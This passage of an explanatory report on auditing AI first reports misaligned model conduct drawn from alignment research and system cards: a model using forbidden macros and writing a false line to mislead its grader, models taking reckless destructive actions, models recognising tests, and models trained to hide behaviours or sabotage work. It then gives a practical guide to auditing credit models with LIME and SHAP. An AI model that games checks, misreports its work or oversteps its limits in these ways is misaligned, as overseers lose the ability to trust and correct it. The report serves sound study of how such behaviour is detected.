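The 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which attributes the low success rate of single auditors partly to their fixating on an early theory. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*. The auditors used different models in the two years, so rows are comparable only within the same year.

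The translation in the last row uses two copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a short English description. The second receives only that description and produces a reconstruction of the activation, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description that omits something important should make the reconstruction worse.

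This procedure does not require every sentence to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description included a source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several words, then check them by other means. In the exercise, the descriptions, unlike the sparse autoencoder, connected the chocolate and the other habits to "known reward model biases".

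A broader test gives less reason to expect that examining a model's internal activity will reveal its problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor investigated each model with different tools and could submit ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best three tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent. No tool that examined internal activity did as well, and one meant to make the model more honest by altering that activity lowered the rate to 22 per cent. The study did not include the translation method, which Anthropic published three months later.

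Sheshadri and colleagues also found that behaviours a model had learned from documents describing them were easier to detect than those it had learned from examples. The 2025 exercise began with such documents, so it may make audits look easier than they are. Still, an auditor who can't get everything should probably ask for the training data first, and would also need to search the right part of it. In the 2026 rerun, AI auditors did better with only the data from the first stage of training than with all of it, because they tended to assume that the fault lay in the later stages and looked there.

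### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now use some of these methods on models they intend to release, and publish the results in *system cards*, long reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests.

A useful case from 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Translations of its activations into text referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, as though it had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to check the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They could confirm this fault from the data without relying on the translated activations.

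In another case, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task prohibited macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the translated activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. An auditor who read only the text would have seen the false statement but no sign of its purpose.

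Anthropic also uses the method to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested. This matters because good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The descriptions indicated such recognition in 16 per cent of one set of tests for destructive actions, though the model never mentioned it in writing. They also indicated it on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

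Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these percentages only to compare one test with another. The percentages do not directly measure how often the model recognised a test, because the researchers sampled 50 words from each response and counted the whole response if the description of any one word referred to a test. If each description had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, 22 per cent of responses would be counted in error. The low figure for ordinary conversations makes an error rate that high unlikely.

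Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". If so, the model did not simply misunderstand its instructions, and clearer instructions might not stop it. But awareness is a strong conclusion to draw from activations, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the weights.

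Anthropic has also tested its audit process. In January 2026, an auditor working with AI tools examined five models without knowing which were normal. The auditor identified the three that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company's work and did not flag the two normal ones. The result was good, but the test was easy because nobody had trained the three models to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI relies more visibly on written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring. Because the model's reasoning is less readable, finding no suspicious passages in it is less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

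Outsiders can mostly assess only the documents that developers publish about their models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's to see how transparent and verifiable they were. It did not evaluate the models themselves.

### What the law asks of frontier developers

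The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document a model's design for the authorities, much as providers of high-risk systems must. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These rules don't entitle users to an explanation of a model's answer. If an employer uses such a model to reject an applicant, the applicant has to ask the employer for an explanation, under Article 86 or the GDPR.

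A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to test their models, report to the European Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. The code mentions ways to make a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, transparent, but only as an example of newer safety measures. Developers have wide discretion over how they evaluate a model, so a developer that tested only behaviour, without examining activations, could probably still comply.

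Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. Like the laws in California and New York, it relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, and it does not appear to require explanations or interpretability. An auditor can ask whether a developer examined a model's internal activity before release if the developer's framework includes that commitment, but will have little basis for asking if the framework commits the developer only to behavioural tests.

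An audit will also depend heavily on the auditor's access to the model. She could try the methods that worked for three of Anthropic's four teams if she had the weights and training data, but if she could only chat with the model, she would have to trust whatever the developer reports in its system card about the model's internals.

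## How an auditor without AI training can use explanations

An internal auditor at a bank is much more likely to examine a model that predicts which loans will go bad than a language model's activations. She may know a lot about lending but nothing about machine learning. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues (2025) work through such a case in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*. They expect internal auditors to need outside experts if the auditors have to add explanations to a system themselves. All of the researchers work for Protiviti, a consultancy, and consultancies sell this kind of help. But the auditor can do much of the work without outside experts.

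Damen and colleagues use a random forest as their example model, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It sorts loans into "good" (repaid) and "bad" (defaulted) using nine facts: age, sex, job, housing, savings, checking account, amount, duration and purpose. They trained it on 80 per cent of a public German dataset of 1,000 loans and tested it on the other 200. It classified 74 per cent of those correctly. Suppose a bank uses this model and its internal auditor has to report on it.

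### A check that needs no explanation

She can start with the test results and a pocket calculator. Damen and colleagues print them like this:

| | Predicted good | Predicted bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually good | 127 | 38 | 165 |
| Actually bad | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| **Total** | **141** | **59** | **200** |

The model was right about 127 + 21 = 148 loans, which is indeed 74 per cent. But approving every application would have been right for 165 loans, or 82.5 per cent. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) leaves accuracy out of its evaluation of a credit model for this reason. In its data, 22 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so a model that always predicted repayment would be 78 per cent accurate but useless.

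The totals are also odd. The table lists 165 of the 200 loans (82.5 per cent) as actually good, but UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data, has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. A random sample of 200 should include about 140 good loans, and fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would include 165 or more. The table's total for "predicted good" is 141, almost exactly the number of actually good loans one would expect.

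The likeliest explanation is that somebody swapped the two axes, so that the columns show what happened and the rows show what the model predicted. This is an inference. Damen and colleagues' own text follows the printed labels, and only the original list of 200 loans could settle the matter. The choice makes a large difference:

| | As printed | Axes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans the model missed | 14 of 35 | 38 of 59 |
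| Good loans the model called bad | 38 of 165 | 14 of 141 |
| Accuracy of the model | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy of always answering "good" | 82.5% | 70.5% |
| Cost of the model's errors | 108 | 204 |
| Cost of approving everyone | 175 | 295 |
| Cost of refusing everyone | 165 | 141 |

The costs use a rule from UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the original version of the data, which counts a missed bad loan as five times as costly as a refused good one. As printed, the model is less accurate than approving everyone but much cheaper. With the axes swapped, it is slightly more accurate than approving everyone, yet the bank would lose less by refusing every applicant. (The dataset deliberately contains far more bad loans than the bank really had, so the costs would look different in normal business.)

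The auditor can conclude that the 74 per cent is no evidence that the model works, but not yet that the model fails, because she doesn't know which version of the table is right. She should ask for the list of loans and count them herself. If the developers can't produce a list that matches their own table, she needs an expert to rerun the test before she spends time on explanations.

### Fixing the question and the standard

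An auditor should ask "Does the model refuse people for reasons that our lending policy or the law forbids?" rather than "Is the model fair?", which is too vague for an audit. She can look up what the policy and the law forbid. She should write the question down before she sees any results. Amsterdam's four measures of bias gave conflicting results, and an auditor who chooses her measure afterwards can pick one that gives the answer she hopes for.

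An auditor should test a bank's lending rules and its model's predictions separately, because some standards apply to every case and others only on average. *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*, a 2021 study by the Dutch central bank (DNB) with another regulator, the AFM, and three large banks, reports that the AFM expects lenders to comply with lending standards in 100 per cent of cases. A bank can meet that for a rule such as a limit on borrowing, but no model predicts every default. The study also found that the supervisors wanted explanations to cover more than the banks thought necessary, so the auditor can't assume that her bank's own standard would satisfy a regulator.

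Public audit offices have published questions that an auditor without AI training can use. The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 framework for algorithms covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics, including explainability. When the office applied it to nine government algorithms in 2022, six did not meet the basic requirements. Verma and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by public audit offices on checking source code, training data and model quality. Much of this work is reading documents and interviewing staff, which auditors already know how to do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for everyone from managers to the people the system affects, but the researchers have tried their method on only two systems.

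If the bank has no written policy on which facts may count against an applicant, the auditor can already report that as a finding. If she needs an expert at this stage, it will most likely be a lawyer.

### Picking the cases

The auditor should choose the cases herself, because the developers may offer their best ones. A reasonable selection would be 30 refusals and 30 approvals drawn at random, a few applications close to the pass mark, and every complaint. If the bank sends some applications to staff for a decision, as the fictional lender in Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* does, she should draw from those too.

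If one refusal in ten has a particular fault, a random sample of 30 refusals has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96). An auditor who finds none can conclude that the fault probably affects fewer than a tenth of refusals, but not that it never happens.

Complaints can reveal a fault that a random sample misses, but the auditor can't use them to estimate how common it is, since people who complain are rarely typical. She should keep complaints separate from the random sample. If she wants to estimate how often something happens in a small group, she should ask a statistician how many cases to draw. She should also compare each applicant's data with the original application before reading any explanation. If a typing error has changed a man's age from 52 to 25, the explanation may correctly report that the system counted his youth against him.

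### Reading the output line by line

Damen and colleagues show LIME's output for one application that the model gave an 82 per cent chance of becoming a bad loan. The main reasons were a low checking account balance and the applicant's young age. The figures below are invented, but based on that case. The applicant is 22 and wants to borrow for 48 months, and the model gives the average applicant a 30 per cent chance of becoming a bad loan.

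| Input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account: little | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Age: 22 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Duration: 48 months | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Savings: little | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Amount: 5,900 marks | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Housing: own | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Job: skilled | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Sex, purpose | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The auditor should begin with the 82 per cent, which is the model's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. The actual default rate among such borrowers may not be 82 in 100. Pratama and Tseng tested their own model and found that its percentages did not match actual default rates. She can ask the bank for the same comparison.

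The meaning of the plus and minus signs, and of the colours, depends on what the model predicts. This model predicts *bad* loans, so a plus counts against the applicant, but in a model that predicts repayment, a plus would count in her favour.

datasetsICR's *german dataset*, the documentation for a similar version of the data, defines "Checking account: little" as less than zero marks, which means the account is overdrawn, not that it holds a small balance. This definition needs to be confirmed with whoever maintains the data, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository warns of severe errors in the coding of the version most people use.

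The two figures for age mean different things. LIME's standard setting sorts ages into four groups, so its line would probably read "27 or under". The +0.11 is an approximate comparison of that age group with everyone older. It does not predict how the model's output would change when the applicant turns 28. SHAP's +0.12 is the part of the gap between this applicant's output and the average output that the Shapley calculation assigns to age. The auditor should therefore ask which applicants were included in the average.

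The baseline plus the SHAP figures must equal the model's prediction, as they do here: 0.30 + 0.52 = 0.82. If they don't, part of the SHAP output is missing or the chart uses a different unit, and the auditor should ask an expert which. LIME's figures don't have to add up to a set total, so she can't compare the 0.18 in one column with the 0.22 in the other.

SHAP can also produce a global chart with a dot for every loan, coloured by whether an input, such as age, was high or low. If the dots for young applicants mostly lie on the "bad" side, being young generally moves the model's prediction towards "bad". The auditor can't use the chart to tell how much age mattered for any one young applicant.

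She can now compare the list with the bank's lending policy. An overdrawn account is presumably a permitted reason. A lawyer needs to review the use of age, and in Germany a score that uses it would probably break the ban that took effect in November 2026. She can report that the model appears to have marked the applicant down for being young, which justifies further tests. She can't conclude from the zero for sex that the model is free of sex bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for sex.

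### How often people misread these charts

Professionals misread explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and showed each one charts from SHAP or from a readable model. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant, and 54.6 per cent did not understand them at all.

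The researchers also watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted income. They had planted faults in the data, such as by changing the age of some high earners to 38, which produced an absurd spike at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. Another participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. In the survey, the researchers relabelled charts so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. People found these explanations about as reasonable as the real ones, though they trusted the model less.

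People without training can do fairly well on simple questions if the chart is clear. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people, most of them not experts, explanations of loan decisions in one of six formats, all based on the same numbers. Average understanding scores were 41 with LIME's format, 39 to 40 with SHAP's two formats, and 23 to 24 with the two formats in which readers had to work out each input's effect themselves.

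But the participants were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and their scores was only 0.33, so their confidence accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores (0.33² = 0.11). The model favoured men, and participants who understood it better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed the bias.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, one participant called a SHAP chart "too difficult for me" and two thought such charts might mislead. Some participants still thought a customer could use one to see where to ask further questions.

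An auditor can guard against misreading a chart by writing down which factors she expects to see before she looks at it, and by asking a colleague to read it separately. If they disagree about what a line means, neither should put it in the report until an expert has explained it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately, so she shouldn't assume that common sense is enough.

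### Changing one input

The next step, which depends much less on reading charts correctly, is to change one fact in the same application and run the model again. The auditor should first submit the application unchanged. If the result isn't 82 per cent, she is testing a different version of the model or different data, and she should stop until someone finds out why.

Suppose that the bank refuses anyone with an estimate of 50 per cent or more, and that she gets these invented results:

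| Change to the application | Estimated chance of a bad loan |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Age 40 instead of 22 | 73% |
| 24 months instead of 48 | 64% |
| Account no longer overdrawn | 58% |
| 24 months and account no longer overdrawn | 41% |

The auditor has now shown that the model gives this applicant a worse estimate at age 22 than at 40. This is stronger evidence than the LIME or SHAP figure because it involves no approximation. She may also conclude that age alone did not cause this refusal, since an estimate of 73 per cent is still too high. But a similar difference could change the outcome for someone at 55 per cent, so she should repeat the test on cases near the pass mark.

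The auditor should choose realistic changes, because the model's output for an unlikely case, such as a 67-year-old apprentice, could be meaningless. She should ask an expert when the facts are closely linked, as age and years in a job are.

The same test works on promises to customers. The invented lender in Compact tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €500 more income a month, or a mortgage €50,000 smaller. The auditor can enter each change and see whether the model approves the loan. If the model still rejects her after either change, the lender gave her false information, whatever the reason.

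The auditor doesn't have to write code for this if the bank gives her a test screen. Tools such as DashAI also produce explanations without programming. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested DashAI with ten novices and ten experts to measure how usable it was and how satisfied they were with its explanations. Neither usability nor satisfaction guarantees that the participants understood the explanations.

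### Repeating the explanation

LIME and the usual versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so the same method can give different figures for the same applicant. The auditor should ask for ten runs, each with different random numbers, because runs with the same random numbers will give the same figures even if the method is unstable. If age comes second in seven runs and third in three, she may report that it was among the top three factors in all ten runs, but not that it was the second most important.

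Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated both methods on a random forest that predicted income. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. A SHAP explanation took about 2.5 seconds, so ten runs for each of 60 cases would take 25 minutes, which is probably manageable for a bank.

Patel also rounded people's ages to a few values before the model received them. The decision changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people, but for 45 to 94 per cent, SHAP's figure for age changed a lot while the decision stayed the same. The order of the factors barely changed. SHAP wasn't necessarily wrong, because rounding changes what the model receives. Still, an auditor should rely more on the order than on the amounts, and ask how the bank prepared its data.

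Different methods can disagree about the order too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, people either settled disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as trusting their favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

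Krishna and colleagues suggest simple measures that an auditor can work out by hand:

agreement on factors = factors in both top lists ÷ length of the list

agreement on rank = factors in the same place in both lists ÷ length of the list

In the invented example, LIME and SHAP give the same top three factors, so their agreement on factors is 3/3. Only the checking account has the same rank in both lists, so their agreement on rank is 1/3.

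High agreement between two explanation methods can still mean little if the model has few inputs. Pratama and Tseng found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten top factors for a model of 32,581 loan applications, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. When any two of the shared factors were compared, the methods agreed on which mattered more about 71 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent.

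Retraining the model can also change the order in which an explanation ranks the inputs. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that in models of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest inputs kept a stable rank from one model to the next, while the ranks of those in between varied a great deal. The third or fourth reason in a refusal letter may therefore be much less stable than the first.

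If both methods rank age near the top, the auditor has more reason to test it, but both methods could be wrong in the same way. If they disagree, she shouldn't average them or choose the one she prefers. Changing the disputed input and rerunning the model will often show whether that input matters. She needs an expert if a factor's effect changes direction between runs, or if the reruns contradict both methods.

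### Comparing groups

So far, the auditor has learned about individual applicants. As in the Dutch audits, she must detect a gap between groups before she can explain or judge it, so she starts by counting the refusals in each group.

*South German Credit* explains that the original records in this dataset combined sex with marital status and gave single men the same code as women who were or had been married, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from them. Yet *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reads the field as 310 women and 690 men, of whom 109 and 191 defaulted. The default rates are therefore 35 and 28 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 60. The two groups probably do differ, but they aren't women and men. Damen and colleagues' column for sex presumably comes from the same field.

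*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that researchers kept using the field for years after the correction appeared. It also describes a reversed code for foreign workers, which made it look as if fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany were German. Anyone who asked whether that was likely would have found the mistake. An auditor can check for such mistakes by counting the records in each category and comparing 20 records with the original files.

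If the groups are sound, SHAP can help find where a gap arises. Suppose the model's average estimate is 36 per cent for one group and 28 for another. Because SHAP's figures add up for every applicant, their averages add up too. The auditor might find that the checking account contributes five of the eight points, age two and duration one. She can conclude that the checking account is the first thing to investigate, but not that the difference is justified, even if overdrawn accounts do predict default.

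The 200 test loans are too few for most of this. With 62 people in one group and 138 in the other, a gap as large as 30 versus 20 per cent in refusal rates would appear by chance about one time in eight, even if the model treated the groups alike. She should ask for a year of real decisions, and for a statistician's help if the groups are still small.

### What reviewers and applicants were told

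For each case in her sample, the auditor should compare the explanation, what the loan officer saw on screen, and the letter to the applicant. If the explanation lists age and the letter mentions only the account, she should ask who removed age and why.

Staff may have been told less about how a model works than the auditor expects. One bank in DNB's study used a ten-variable model to mark mortgages with traffic-light colours, but did not show employees exactly how it worked in case someone gamed the system. That worry is legitimate, but withholding the details leaves employees little basis for overruling a red light.

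Letters need extra care if a language model wrote them. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main factors behind a prediction and asked for two or three sentences in plain language. In the case they examined, it wrote that three factors raised the risk, although the figures it was given showed that they lowered it. This is only one case, and a larger model would probably do better. But the text read well, so nobody would have spotted the error without checking the figures.

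The auditor can check for this by hand. She underlines each factor in the letter, finds it in the list and checks whether its direction is the same in both. Any mismatch proves that the letter does not reflect the explanation. Even if every factor matches, the explanation itself may be wrong about the model. If she finds several mismatches, she should ask an expert to check the letters in bulk and a lawyer to decide whether the bank has to write to customers again.

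### Recording the evidence

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work and get the same results, so the file needs:

- the version of the model, with a digital fingerprint of it;
- the data, and how the bank prepared them;
- the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the random numbers;
- every output, including the ones that she decided not to rely on;
- who ran each test and when;
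- whatever she asked for and didn't get.

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the model. If anyone alters the model, the code changes. Patel recorded the fingerprint before producing any explanations and checked it again afterwards. An auditor who does this can show that she tested the same model throughout, and can compare its fingerprint with that of the model in daily use. Saved files also let an auditor recalculate published figures. When Pratama and Tseng recalculated an AUC for their own model, which they had earlier reported as 0.96, they got 0.954.

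The auditor's conclusion should be no stronger than the evidence. Auditors distinguish between reasonable assurance, which requires more extensive work, and limited assurance. A test of sixty cases with two explanation methods would probably support only limited assurance. She may write, "In the cases we tested, the model gave younger applicants worse estimates." To write that the model complies with the AI Act, she will need a technical expert and a lawyer.

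### When the bank chooses the explanation

An auditor often receives explanations that the developers produced. The developers chose the method, the comparison group and the number of factors to list, and they have an interest in the result. In the invented example, a report that names the two main factors would list the account and age if it used LIME, but the account and duration if it used SHAP. A bank worried about age appearing in the report has a reason to prefer SHAP, and could defend the choice as normal. Damen and colleagues also warn that developers can make explanations misleading on purpose.

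Internal auditors also have a conflict of interest, and Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent. Damen and colleagues suggest that if the bank has no explanations, the internal auditor may have to add them with outside help. That could be the only way to test the model, but she would then be judging a system she had helped to build. Kim and colleagues prefer third parties for this reason.

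The most direct remedy is to rerun the explanations independently. The auditor, or an expert who answers to her, chooses two explanation methods and a comparison group before seeing any results, runs the methods on her own cases and compares the results with the bank's. The bank should have to explain any differences, though they don't prove bad faith, since methods often give different results even when used honestly.

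To rerun the explanations, the auditor needs direct access to the model and the data. The usual versions of LIME and SHAP work by sending applications to the model and recording its outputs, and they need only some real applications for comparison, so the bank can allow a rerun without handing over the code. With only a folder of finished charts, she can't change an input, repeat a run or find out which cases the bank left out.

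If the bank says that even this would expose trade secrets, it can give the model, data and settings under seal to a court, a regulator or an expert bound to secrecy, who runs the agreed tests and reports only the results. The EU's highest court set out a similar procedure in CK's case, and the list that the Vienna court's expert drew up is a good starting point for deciding what to hand over. The bank should also lodge the model's fingerprint at the start, so that everyone knows which model the expert tested.

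If the bank refuses all three, the auditor should report that she could not test the model. The statement "We found no evidence of discrimination" would be true, but readers would assume she had tested the model.
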